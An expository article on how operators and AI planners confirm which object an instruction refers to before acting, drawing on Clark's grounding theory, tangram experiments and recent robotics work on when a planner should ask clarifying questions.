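# How Human Operators and AI Planners Confirm Shared Referents Before Execution

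## Referents, common ground and the moment of execution

When a person gives an AI system a task in ordinary language, some of the words must refer to particular things, such as one crate among many, a file, a database row, or a way of moving or deleting something. These things are the words' referents. Before the system acts, the person who gave the instruction (the operator) and the system that turns it into a sequence of actions and runs them (the planner) need an exchange to establish whether the instruction and the plan concern the same referents. Some planners drive robots and others use software tools on web pages, files and databases, but the difficulty is much the same. The study of these exchanges owes most to the psychology of conversation. In the 1980s, Herbert Clark and his colleagues at Stanford worked out how two people come to agree on what they are talking about. Computational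 linguists and roboticists then tried to build the same process into machines.

In a hypothetical warehouse, an operator in the office types an instruction at 9:00 telling a mobile robot's planner to take "the blue crate by the door" to bay 3. There are two blue crates by the loading door, B17 on the left and B42 on the right. The planner asks whether the operator means B17, on the left. The operator does, and answers yes at 9:01. At 9:04 a worker swaps the two crates. At 9:06 the robot goes to the left of the door, picks up the crate there, which is now B42, and takes it to bay 3.

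Neither the operator nor the worker did anything wrong. To see what went wrong, one has to separate four moments. At the utterance, the planner's world model (its stored description of the objects around it and their states) contains two crates that fit the operator's words, and these form the candidate set. The confirmation reduces the set to one crate and fixes a binding, a link from the operator's words to a concrete thing in a given state of the world. The warehouse then changes, but the world model is not updated. At execution, the robot applies the old binding. The confirmation happens at check time and the lifting at use time, five minutes later.

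The planner in this story stored the confirmed crate as a place on the floor. If it had stored the label, and the robot had read the label before lifting, the swap would have done no harm. But if the operator only wanted the left side of the doorway clear, the planner was right to store the place. B42 was then the correct crate to take at 9:06, and a robot that went looking for B17 would have failed. The operator's "yes" at 9:01 could have meant either moving B17 or clearing that space.

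An operator who wanted B17 and finds B42 in bay 3 cannot tell from the crate alone which of three errors occurred. The first is a wrong pick. The planner's reference resolution, the step that works out which object in the world model an expression refers to, returns B42, and the robot fetches it without the planner asking for confirmation. The operator has no chance to notice the error until the robot moves. The second is a false agreement, in which both sides go ahead as if they shared a referent while their bindings differ. The planner has settled on B42 and asks, "the one on the right?" The operator pictures the door from the yard outside, where B17 is on the right, and says yes. The third is a stale confirmation, as with the swapped crates. The confirmation was correct at check time, but by use time the same stored description picks out a different crate.

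These failures need different remedies. A more careful question at 9:01 can catch a wrong pick and may prevent a false agreement, but it does nothing about the worker's later swap. Revalidation, which tests the binding just before the robot lifts, can catch the swap but not a false agreement, because the robot would confirm that B42 is still on the right of the door and take it.

### How two people settle on a referent

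Psychologists once treated referring as something a speaker does alone. In David Olson's version, which Clark and Bangerter (2004) describe in *Changing ideas about reference*, the speaker looks over the alternatives, chooses a description just sufficient to single out the target (such as "the small circle" when "the circle" would be ambiguous), says it and is done. By that standard, the operator at 9:00 simply chose an inadequate description.

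Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argued that the standard is wrong for conversation. In recorded talk, speakers start with descriptions they know to be inadequate, add to them halfway through, end with rising intonation to check whether the listener has identified the referent, or stop and let the listener supply the noun. This behaviour would be odd if the speaker were working alone, but it makes sense if speaker and listener share the job of establishing the reference and finish only when both accept it.

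In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) turned this into a general model of how anything enters common ground, which is what both parties know and know that they share. They call the process grounding and divide it into two phases. In the presentation phase, A says something, assuming that if B gives evidence of a certain strength, A can conclude that B has understood. In the acceptance phase, B gives that evidence, assuming that A will notice it and reach that conclusion. A has not contributed to the discourse until this happens. In the warehouse, the 9:00 instruction is a presentation. The planner's question about B17 opens the acceptance phase and is itself a presentation, which the operator accepts with "yes".

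Their example of what happens otherwise resembles the crate example. Ann tells Bob "She's leaving" and means Connie, but Bob thinks she means Diane. Ann and Bob now have different assumptions about their common ground, and whatever they say next builds on that mismatch.

B can show understanding in five ways, which Clark and Schaefer rank roughly from weakest to strongest: B keeps paying attention, goes on to a relevant next contribution, nods or says "uh huh", demonstrates what B has understood (with a paraphrase, for instance), or repeats A's words verbatim. Traum, in *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, disputes the top of the ranking, arguing that demonstration is usually better evidence than repetition because it shows some understanding as well as perception. The crate example supports this. A planner that repeats "the blue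 crate by the door" still leaves open whether it means B17 or B42, whereas one that says "B17, on the left" lets the operator correct a wrong choice.

Repetition is useful when the exact words matter. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, report that customers of British directory enquiries read the telephone number back more than 70 per cent of the time. The exact wording of a crate label matters too, so an operator who hears "B17" over a bad radio link does well to read it back.

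Traum has a deeper worry about the second-weakest kind of evidence, which is B going on to the next thing. If that next thing would have been just as relevant had A never spoken, B may have understood A or may simply have been oblivious. Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, describes a case that fits this worry. A user types a command to copy a report into a directory called "public" and gets a bare prompt. He copies a budget the same way and gets another prompt. He had forgotten to create the directory, so the system wrote the report to a file named "public" and then overwrote it with the budget. The user and the system had bound "public" to different things, and the prompt, the only evidence available, was consistent with both. If the directory had existed when he looked but a colleague had deleted it before he typed, the report would have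 been lost in the same way, but the cause would have been an outdated belief.

The other party must also hear and accept each acceptance, so the acknowledgements could go on forever. Clark and Schaefer answer that people expect each round to need weaker evidence than the last, so the chain soon ends with somebody carrying on. Traum doubts that this solves the problem, because at some point "little evidence" has to become "none needed" and the model does not specify where. He also cites a proof by Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses that no number of acknowledgements can guarantee perfect mutual belief over a noisy channel.

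### Enough for current purposes

People get by because they settle for less than perfect mutual belief. Clark and Schaefer's grounding criterion is that speaker and listener mutually believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". How much understanding is sufficient depends on the purpose. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's example of someone explaining where he lives, the criterion is higher for a guest who has to find the house than for a stranger making small talk at a party. In Brennan's example, a man who invites a colleague to lunch by email wants a firm reply if he hates waiting alone in restaurants, but does not much care if he will be at the bar anyway.

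The right amount of confirmation for the crates depends on what is in them. The planner could reasonably act on a guess if both hold packing paper, but not if B42 holds solvents for another site. However, the operator and the planner may set different criteria for sufficient confirmation without noticing. Clark and Brennan mention a father who teaches a five-year-old boy a game and keeps testing him long after the boy thinks he has understood. A planner's designers set its criterion, and the operator may never have seen that setting.

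Listeners are also under pressure to accept a description too early. Rejecting it suggests that the speaker chose it badly or that the listener is slow, and it adds turns to the conversation. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that listeners tolerate some lack of understanding, and even feign understanding, in the hope that later talk will fill the gaps or that the gaps will not matter. An operator answering a planner's question is in the listener's position, which is one reason a bare "yes" can mislead.

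Clark and Schaefer's model also works only in retrospect, which is a problem for a machine that must decide when to start. Traum compares two exchanges about a toy railway problem. In the first, a speaker says "Move the boxcar to Corning" and "and load it with oranges", and the partner then says "ok". In the second, the partner says "ok" after each part. By Clark and Schaefer's rules the first exchange is one contribution and the second is two, yet they are identical up to the word "Corning". An agent in the middle of the conversation cannot tell from the utterance whether the presentation is complete. A planner that treats "yes" at 9:01 as the complete reply may find that the operator was still typing "but weigh it first". In his 1994 doctoral thesis, Traum rebuilt the model from units that a single utterance can complete, so that an agent can update its record after each one without looking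 ahead.

### The tangram experiment

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tested the collaborative view with a version of a matching game that Robert Krauss and Sam Glucksberg had used earlier. Eight pairs of Stanford students sat at tables with an opaque screen between them. Both students in a pair had the same twelve cards, each showing a tangram, a black figure made of seven simple shapes that may look vaguely like a person or an animal. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order, in two rows of six. The other, the matcher, had them in random order and had to rearrange them to match. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair played six rounds in about 25 minutes, and the experimenters put both sets of cards into new random orders between rounds.

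On the first trial, directors used an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure. By the sixth, they used 8 words and about one turn. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating who sticks two arms out in front, and eventually called it "the ice skater". The share of figures that pairs settled with just a noun phrase from the director and an "okay" or similar reply from the matcher rose from 18 to 84 per cent.

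Descriptions seem to get shorter mainly because both partners have already accepted them, not because fewer cards remain as a trial goes on. Having fewer cards does reduce the information needed to pick out the target, and word counts on the first trial fell steeply, by 4.6 words per position from the first position to the twelfth. On the sixth trial they fell by only 0.4 words per position, although the number of remaining cards shrank in the same way. By then the pairs had agreed on descriptions, and the other cards hardly mattered. Earlier experiments by Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer support this explanation, since speakers who repeated a reference shortened it less when the listener could not answer.

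Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain why directors did not give a full, careful description at once. They propose a principle of least collaborative effort, under which partners try to minimise the work that both of them do, from the first mention to the mutual acceptance. This replaces the older idea that speakers look for the shortest phrase that will do. A rough description and a quick question often take less total effort than a perfect description. The speaker may have no time to plan one, may have too much to convey in one piece, or may not know what the listener will find clear. On this account, "the blue crate by the door" was a sensible thing to type, because it took the operator only a moment and a planner with both crates in its world model is better placed to detect the ambiguity than an operator who remembers one. Training operators to speak more precisely would probably have only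 a limited effect.

The error rate was 2 per cent. The clock stopped only when the students were satisfied that they had finished, so the errors were presumably false agreements. They occurred even though the students had identical cards, could ask anything they wanted and were trying to be accurate. The sample was only eight pairs of undergraduates, but the figure is a useful lower bound on the error rate to expect from talk alone under good conditions.

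After the first trial, a director could identify a figure by a lasting property, such as its shape, or a temporary one, such as its place in the previous round. Ninety per cent of references used only lasting properties, 2 per cent only temporary ones, and 7 per cent a mixture. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain that temporary properties, including location, are easy to confuse because they can change from one act of identification to the next. The students knew that the cards would move between rounds, but the operator who typed "by the door" had no warning that the crates might move.

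### The same scene, two descriptions

In AI research, "grounding" often has a quite different sense. Symbol grounding, a term that goes back to a 1990 paper by Stevan Harnad, means linking words to perceptions, so that "blue crate" connects with certain patterns in a camera image. Benotti and Blackburn (2021), in *Grounding as a Collaborative Process*, distinguish it from grounding in Clark's sense. They also argue that accurate links between words and sensor data are neither necessary nor sufficient for attributing meaning to what a system says. They argue that human perception and memory are also unreliable and differ from one person to the next, and that people cope by negotiating.

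Whatever one makes of the claim about meaning, the two problems do come apart in the warehouse. A detector could label every blue crate in the building correctly and still leave the planner with two candidates at 9:00. A planner with no camera at all, working from inventory records, could settle on B17 with the operator by asking about the label. (The robot will need perception at 9:06, of course, when it has to find the crate that carries that label.)

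Benotti and Blackburn give an example from GuessWhat?!, a game in which one player identifies an object in a picture by asking yes/no questions. In one dialogue, a model from 2017 answered nine of the ten questions correctly but failed on "Is it the second one?" Earlier questions had narrowed the discussion to four women at the back, counted from right to left, and "second" meant the second of those four. One dialogue with a model that old doesn't show how current systems perform. But even a perfect camera could not have supplied the missing information, which was in the earlier conversation.

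A person and a machine that face the same two crates therefore at first share only a scene. Traum complains that most AI researchers who worked on dialogue assumed that information becomes common ground simply because both parties are present. This assumption is especially weak when one party is a machine. *Investigating Fluidity for Human-Robot Interaction with Real-time, Real-world Grounding Strategies* (Hough and Schlangen, 2016) describes a robot arm that moves puzzle pieces on spoken request. The user sees a red cross, but the robot's world model represents it as an identifier, coordinates, colour values and a count of edges. A separate classifier for each word turns these numbers into a probability for every piece on the table. The system can make errors when it recognises the words, tracks the objects, resolves the reference, infers the user's intention or carries out the movement,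 and the user sees none of this until the arm moves.

Hough and Schlangen partly accept the claim in the title of an earlier paper by Geert-Jan Kruijff, "There is no common ground in human-robot interaction", but argue that a robot can still understand well enough for current purposes if it has ways of dealing with its uncertainty. In their design, the arm's movement gives the user evidence of how the robot has interpreted the instruction. If the arm heads for the wrong piece, the user can say "no, the other red cross", and the arm changes course. The software also estimates when the movement has made the robot's goal clear to the user, because a correction or a "right" that comes earlier may be about something else.

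The operator and the planner do not have to describe an object in the same way. One pair in the tangram experiment never agreed on what a certain figure looked like and got by with "your monk and my machine-gun". Similarly, the operator can say "crate by the door" while the planner stores a label and coordinates, as long as both have evidence that the two descriptions refer to the same crate. The tangram pair knew that they saw the figure differently, however, whereas dialogue systems tend to hide such differences. Benotti and Blackburn point out that a system may produce words it cannot interpret, and that people who read its fluent sentences then expect more common ground than there is.

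### What the medium costs

How much evidence people exchange depends on the effort it takes, which varies with the medium. Clark and Brennan describe media by eight properties. Copresence means that both parties are in the same surroundings. Visibility and audibility mean that they can see and hear each other. In a cotemporal medium, a message arrives roughly as the sender produces it. In a simultaneous one, both parties can send at once, and in a sequential one, the turns stay in order. A reviewable medium lets the receiver go back to a message, and a revisable one lets the sender change a message before sending it. The right-hand column below applies these properties to the warehouse.

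| Medium | Properties it has | Ways to settle "B17 or B42?" |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Copresence, visibility, audibility, cotemporality, simultaneity, sequentiality | The operator points |
| Telephone | Audibility, cotemporality, simultaneity, sequentiality | A description, with corrections in mid-sentence |
| Text terminal | Cotemporality, sequentiality, reviewability | A label, which stays on the screen for both |
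| Email | Reviewability, revisability | One long message that tries to foresee every question |

They also list eleven costs. Speakers bear the costs of formulating and producing an utterance, listeners those of receiving and understanding it, and both share the other seven: starting up, delay, poor timing, changing speakers, showing things, making mistakes and repairing them. People trade one cost against another. Pointing at a crate takes almost no effort when both parties stand in front of it and is impossible by email. Typing takes more effort than speaking, so people who type use fewer words, and some of the words they leave out are checks. Philip Cohen compared pairs who assembled a water pump over the telephone with pairs who did so by keyboard. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs report that instructors on the telephone were more likely to ask their partners explicitly to identify a part before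 going on. An operator who types to a planner is using the medium in which Cohen's pairs checked references less.

Delay is where a planner's situation differs most from conversation. According to Clark and Brennan, delay is a serious problem in live conversation, mainly because people read meaning into it. A silence on the telephone makes the other person wonder, and even when the reason is plain, they still have to wait. Delay does no harm in email, by their account, because nobody notices the gaps. But for anyone acting on a changing world, a slow medium does more harm than a fast one. If an operator answers the question about B17 by email after lunch, Clark and Brennan's account would count no harm from the delay, even though the worker has had several hours to move the crates.

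The theory offers little guidance about those hours. Within a tangram trial, only the matcher moved the cards. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs allow that partners can revoke a mutual acceptance if they find it was premature or mistaken, but the operator's "yes" at 9:01 was neither. Rechecking what the operator had meant would only have confirmed B17 again. The robot would have had to look at the crate at 9:06 to find out that B42 was standing in B17's place.

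## Finding the candidate objects and deciding whether to ask

At 9:00 the warehouse planner had only the phrase "the blue crate by the door", and a moment later it produced a question about B17. To produce such a question, a planner lists the objects in its world model, scores how well each fits the phrase, drops those below a threshold and counts the rest. If one object remains, it acts. If several remain, it asks which one the operator means. If none remains, it has to look again or tell the operator that it cannot find the object.

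Suppose the world model also holds B09, a turquoise crate several metres inside the hall, and the planner gives B17 a score of 0.62, B42 0.33 and B09 0.05 (invented numbers). A threshold of 0.25 leaves B17 and B42, so the planner asks. With a threshold of 0.5, it would keep only B17 and set off without asking. With 0.04, it would also ask about B09. The candidate list matters even more than the threshold, because an object missing from the list cannot get a score. If a pallet hides B42 from the camera, B17 gets nearly all the probability and the planner cannot detect the ambiguity.

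### Ambiguous, vague or out of sight

Several problems can leave a planner unsure, and asking "which one?" solves only one of them. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) criticizes roboticists for using the three terms in its title almost interchangeably. It defines an instruction as ambiguous if it has two or more distinct readings, as "pick up the apple on the table" does when there are several apples. An instruction is vague if it contains a concept with no sharp boundary, as in "clean this table thoroughly". Uncertainty is missing knowledge. For example, a robot told to fetch the toy car from under the table may be unable to see there, and the paper says it should then move to get a better view. Asking the operator may not help, because the operator may know no more than the robot does.

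One sentence can be both ambiguous and vague. In a room with several tables, "Move closer to the table" leaves open which table and how close. In the operator's phrase in the warehouse, "the blue crate" is ambiguous and "by the door" is vague. The planner could resolve the ambiguity by asking "B17 or B42?" If the operator had typed "clear the crates near the door", the planner would have had to propose a boundary, such as everything within three metres, instead of offering two labels.

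A single confidence score hides these differences. Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, therefore estimate separately how clear a request is, how familiar the task is and how likely the plan is to succeed. For familiarity, they train a small network on known tasks to reproduce the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The worse the trained network matches that output on a new task, the less the task resembles the known ones. This estimate is useful because asking which crate the operator means doesn't help a planner that has never handled crates. However, Yin and colleagues then merge the three estimates into one number, and a planner that has to choose between kinds of question would need to keep them separate.

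Some instructions call for no question about the referent. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) separates ambiguous instructions from infeasible ones, which need an object, place or ability that the robot lacks, and from unsafe ones, which break a safety rule or come from someone without authority. Its planner should ask about ambiguous instructions and refuse infeasible or unsafe ones.

### Searching a scene graph for the cause

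A planner that can identify the source of its uncertainty can ask about that source. *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents SG-CoT, which was built for this purpose. SG-CoT stores the world model as a scene graph. Each object is a node with attributes such as colour and size, and each relation between two objects, such as "inside" or "left of", is an edge. A vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) produces the graph from a camera picture in one pass.

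Rana and colleagues define the candidate set as all objects that have every attribute in the instruction. They call the problem multiplicity if the set has more than one object, and absence if it is empty. With several robots there is also a partial view, in which a matching object exists but the robot cannot see it. They add underspecification for instructions that name no particular object, such as "place something over the green bowl".

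The planning language model receives the instruction, a list of the detected objects, and the vocabulary of attributes and relations, but never the whole graph. It requests further information from the graph through two functions, one that looks up nodes and one that looks up edges. After each result, it can make another request, ask the user a question, or commit to a plan. In one example, the user wants the block inside the red bowl moved to the green bowl. A node request returns two red bowls, and two edge requests show a yellow block in one and a blue block in the other, so the model asks whether the user means the yellow or the blue block. The phrase "red bowl" caused the ambiguity, but the question is about the blocks, which are easier to tell apart. After the user answers, the model checks that there is only one green bowl before it acts.

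Rana and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm on a tabletop, in 100 clear scenes and 300 that they had altered by duplicating the target, removing it or replacing its name with a vague word. They measured how often the planner noticed the problem and asked, and how often it completed the task. The table shows their results with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, alongside those for Inner Monologue, an older method that feeds observations back to the model as it plans.

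| Problem in the scene | SG-CoT asked | SG-CoT completed the task | Inner Monologue asked | Inner Monologue completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two matching objects | 77% | 51% | 70% | 62% |
| No matching object | 96% | 86% | 81% | 48% |
| Vague word for the object | 99% | 98% | 95% | 93% |

The first row, the crate problem, is the one where SG-CoT completes fewer tasks than the older method. Rana and colleagues point out that when either of two red blocks fits the instruction, the model may just pick one, whereas a missing block causes a problem immediately. This explains why the planner sometimes failed to ask. But in at least 26 of the 100 trials it did ask and the task still failed, probably because of a rule of the test. The model had to label each question with the type of problem. A wrong label ended the trial, while with a right one the simulator supplied the correct target.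 The completion figures therefore show whether the model identified the type of problem, not whether a person could have understood and answered the question.

Repeated look-ups seem to account for most of SG-CoT's success. When Rana and colleagues gave the model the entire graph at once and allowed no requests, overall completion with Gemini fell from 78 to 39 per cent. With a single request, it was 53 per cent. SG-CoT used about 17 times as many input tokens per trial as Inner Monologue. In a further 200 trials, two robots could each see only part of the table and could ask each other questions. SG-CoT completed 75 per cent of these tasks without any human answers, against 59 per cent for the next best method. All of these trials were simulated. In a real warehouse, the vision-language model might leave B42 out of the graph, and then every look-up would return only one crate by the door.

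### Asking only what the plan depends on

A planner can also assign each object a probability instead of requiring it to match every attribute. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this for a search-and-rescue drone in *Knowing When to Ask*. A language model reads the instruction, a map of the detected objects and whatever the system has learned so far, then gives each object a prior probability of being the target. Objects at or above a threshold τ, set by the designers, form the candidate set. If the set contains more than one object, the planner can compare sizes or distances, choose at random or ask the operator. For example, it can identify "the nearest box" by measuring distances, without asking. The planner adds what it learns to its knowledge and repeats the process until one target is left. The procedure doesn't check whether objects given a probability of 0.6 are the target 60% of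 the time.

Fang and colleagues treat obstacles separately from the target and optimise the questions about them. Once the target is fixed, a path search looks for routes under different assumptions about what the drone can pass. An uncertain obstacle is worth asking about only if the answer would change the best route. In their example, the drone has to carry medicine past a fire, a net, some smoke and a yellow box. No candidate route goes through the box, so the planner never asks about it. It asks about the fire and the smoke and puts off asking about the net, because the fire is very probably impassable and confirming this would usually make the question about the net unnecessary.

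The planner finds the order of questions with the lowest total penalty by working backwards from every state of knowledge in which only one route is left. Each interruption adds 10 units to the penalty, and each object in the question adds 1. Asking about two obstacles together adds 12, while asking about one adds 11, plus another 11 if the answer does not settle the route. So asking one at a time gives a lower penalty on average only if the first answer settles the route more than about 91 per cent of the time.

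In simulations of 20 simple and 5 complex scenes, each run five times, a version of the planner that never asked questions succeeded in 71 per cent of the simple runs and 40 per cent of the complex ones. The full planner and a version that asked about every uncertainty both succeeded every time, but the full planner asked 56.8 per cent fewer questions. In a 12-by-6-metre hall, a real drone was given three commands, once with each version. The version that never asked succeeded in one flight out of three, and the other two succeeded in all of them. The full planner asked an average of 1.3 questions, compared with 2.7 for the version that asked about every uncertainty. Two of the commands did not say which box held the medicine, and both times the version that never asked went to the nearest box, which was the wrong one.

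The full planner made these savings by asking fewer questions about obstacles, not about the target. When the command left unclear which box was meant, both versions that could ask always asked about that first. The experiment shows that asking "B17 or B42?" helps, but it provides little evidence about when a planner can safely skip that question.

### Setting the threshold from past cases

KnowNo is the best-known attempt to replace a hand-picked threshold with one that has a guarantee. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built it on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses any model's scores to form a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The language model first writes up to four possible next steps as lettered options, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and each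 option's score is the probability the model gives to its letter. Scoring letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

To find the threshold, the designers collect calibration cases, which are example scenes with instructions and the correct option for each. Ren and colleagues used 400. For each case, the designers calculate a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. They sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where N is the number of cases and ε is the failure rate they are willing to accept. For 400 cases and a failure rate of 15 per cent, this is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to position 341. If the score there is 0.75, the prediction set consists of all options with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

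For the crates, the set contains B17 (0.62) and B42 (0.33) but not B09 (0.05). Because the set has two members, the planner asks. If the scores had been 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the set would have contained only B17, and the robot would have fetched it. If the warehouse tolerated only 5 per cent failures, the position would move up to 381, the threshold would probably drop, and the question might include B09 too.

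The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new case comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its nonconformity score is equally likely to land in any of the 401 positions. The chance that it is among the lowest 341 is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85 per cent, and whenever it is, the correct option is in the set. An unlucky sample of calibration cases could still give a poor threshold, so Ren and colleagues make the threshold stricter to ensure that the guarantee holds for 99 per cent of calibration samples. The guarantee does not depend on the model's confidence being accurate. GPT-3.5 had a marked bias towards options D and E in their kitchen tasks, and KnowNo still reached its target, but the robot needed help in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent with the better model, PaLM 2.

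Sun and colleagues' objection that KnowNo overlooks vagueness is a little harsh, since one of Ren and colleagues' test settings used phrases such as "a few blocks", which KnowNo turned into a choice between definite options. But KnowNo needs a definite right answer for each calibration case, and "a few" may not have one.

The 85 per cent is an average over all cases, including those in which the robot asks, so the robot may be right less often when it acts without asking. In the kitchen tests, the robot asked in 67 per cent of trials and its plan was right in 87 per cent. These results would satisfy the guarantee even if all the wrong plans came from the third of trials in which the robot did not ask, and about four in ten of the plans in those trials would then have been wrong. The true share was probably lower, but an operator would want to know it when the robot acts without asking.

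The condition that new cases resemble the calibration cases is also hard to meet. If the designers had calibrated the warehouse planner at a site where no two crates had the same colour, the model would nearly always have given the right crate high confidence, and the threshold might have come out at 0.5. At the new site, with two blue crates by the door, only B17 would pass the threshold and the robot would leave without asking. Derner notes that the guarantee does not hold when the domain changes. Somebody has to notice that the old cases no longer fit, but recalibrating does not take very long. Labelling took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for tasks with several steps.

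Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that the person answers faithfully. The guarantee ends with the answer, so it does not cover the worker's swap three minutes later. The extension to several steps does not cover the swap either, unless the calibration cases include people who move things. It uses the lowest confidence over a whole sequence of steps to account for how the robot's own actions change what it sees next, but it does not compute a new set between the operator's answer and the lift.

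### What a question is worth

KnowNo's designers choose one failure rate for all tasks, whatever the crates contain, although the grounding criterion implies that it should vary with the purpose. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) expresses the same idea in terms of expected regret, which is how much worse a person expects to do by acting now than by acting with full information. On this account, people ask clarifying questions when they are unsure and a mistake would have serious consequences, and uncertainty alone has little effect on whether they ask.

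A planner can apply the idea with four numbers. Let p be the probability that its best candidate is right, L the loss from taking the wrong object, c the cost of a question and r the probability that the answer leads it to the right object. Acting at once has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Asking costs c, plus a loss of (1 − r)L from wrong or misunderstood answers. The planner should therefore ask when

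(1 − p)L > c + (1 − r)L.

This is the same as asking whenever p is below r − c/L. The table gives costs in minutes of work, and all its figures are invented.

| Situation | p | L | c | r | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crates at 9:00 | 0.62 | 20 | 2 | 0.95 | 7.6 | 3.0 | Ask |
| A clearer description | 0.90 | 20 | 2 | 0.95 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Act |
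| Both crates hold packing paper | 0.62 | 4 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 2.2 | Act |
| A clearer description, but one crate holds solvents | 0.90 | 600 | 2 | 0.95 | 60 | 32 | Ask |
| The operator often mixes up the labels | 0.62 | 20 | 2 | 0.70 | 7.6 | 8.0 | Act |

If p is higher than r, the rule never recommends a question, however large the loss, because it assumes that the planner drops its own estimate and follows the answer. A planner that is 97 per cent sure of B17, with an operator who is right 95 per cent of the time, can do better by combining its estimate with the operator's answer. If their errors are independent, the probability of B17 rises to 99.8 per cent when the operator also says B17 and falls to 63 per cent when the operator says B42. That disagreement is good reason to ask again or look at the label before lifting a crate of solvents.

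*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) uses a slightly richer version for robots that have failed at a task and must work out why. Penalties are measured in units of one retry. A repair carries a penalty of 1, plus 10 if it is wrong, and a question carries a penalty of 3. The simulated person gives the right cause 80 per cent of the time, a wrong cause 5 per cent and an unhelpful reply 15 per cent, which leaves the robot with its own guess. The robot should ask if the probability that its diagnosis is right is below about 0.59. At 40 per cent, the expected penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, while at 80 per cent it is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. If the penalty for a question is 10, the robot should never ask.

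Getting trustworthy values for p and r is much harder than doing the arithmetic. Pathak and Krishna gave six open vision-language models the costs and let them decide whether to ask. None of them asked less in the way the rule requires as the cost of a question rose from 1 to 10. Qwen2.5-VL asked every time, and Llama 3.2 asked in 19 to 29 per cent of cases. The models' stated confidence was useless as a value for p. On grasp failures, Qwen always gave 50 out of 100 and Cosmos-Reason2 always gave 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. These models were small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and were diagnosing failures rather than choosing between objects, so the result may not carry over to the best current systems. Pathak and Krishna still sensibly advise taking p from the planner's measured accuracy on similar tasks rather than from its stated confidence.

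The value of r depends on the planner as well as the person. When the simulated person paraphrased the listed causes, with phrases like "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", Qwen's accuracy after the answer fell from 79 to 54 per cent, while that of two other models held steady. Similarly, an operator may correctly answer "the one with the dent" and the planner may still choose the wrong crate.

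Derner extends the cost rule to instructions that may be infeasible or unsafe. The operator of his system fills in a table with the loss for each combination of condition and response. In his own table, executing an ambiguous instruction has a loss of 5, executing an unsafe one has a loss of 20, and asking an unnecessary question has a loss of 1. Under this table, the robot should execute only if the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds 5/6 when the alternative is that it is ambiguous, and 18/19 when the alternative is that it is unsafe. To estimate these probabilities, he asks a language model the same question ten times, combines the answers with its graded ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, and fits the combination to known cases. The ratings were needed because the ten answers are often unanimous, and a unanimous vote gives only a yes or a no. For two of the six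 model configurations, a version that relied on the vote alone never executed a clear instruction.

On household instructions, this method had a mean loss of 0.28 per instruction, against 0.57 to 0.83 for a direct prompt, a prompt that stated the penalties, and an agent without a gate. Its loss was significantly lower in all 18 comparisons. In two new robot settings, with nothing refitted, its loss was significantly lower in only 9 of 18 comparisons, though never significantly higher. Calibrated probabilities therefore also work less well in a new setting, though the decline seems gradual. The tests used three small models and written descriptions of scenes, with no robot.

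### The operator's time

Operators don't want a robot that keeps asking questions, and the results for KnowNo give this objection some support. When Ren and colleagues had a real arm sort toy food over several steps, with a target success rate of 75 per cent, the robot needed help in 92 per cent of trials and at 58 per cent of steps. This improved on a simpler method, which needed help in every trial, but an operator who has to answer at more than half the steps could almost as well direct the arm by hand.

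Frequent questions may also make the answers worse, since an operator who has already answered many is under even more pressure to say yes too early. If r for the crates dropped from 0.95 to 0.80, the expected time lost by asking would rise from 3 minutes to 6, and asking would lose most of its advantage over acting. This is conjecture, because the experiments with KnowNo, SG-CoT and Pathak and Krishna's failing robots all assumed or simulated the person who answers, so they didn't test the effect of fatigue.

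The better reply to the objection is that many questions are not worth asking. One common method chooses the question that most reduces the planner's uncertainty. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) measures the reduction as the expected drop in entropy, and its robot asks only if the gain outweighs the burden of interrupting. For the three crates, "Do you mean B17?" would remove about 0.96 bits of uncertainty on average, while "Is it one of the two by the door?" would remove only 0.29. But if B17 and B42 hold the same packing paper and the operator merely needs some, there is no reason to ask the first question, even though it would still remove 0.96 bits.

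Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, instead base the decision to ask on how much the answer would improve the task's outcome. Their system, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose several weighted guesses about what the user wants. For each guess, it simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how well the best action after that answer would turn out, then averages these estimates. It asks only if this average, minus a penalty for reading the question and writing the answer, exceeds the value of acting at once. In a simulated kitchen with over 230 objects and a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences when given examples of other users' preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied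 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50 per cent, roughly the same as a system that always asked, but asked only an eleventh as many questions. Here, too, a language model played the user.

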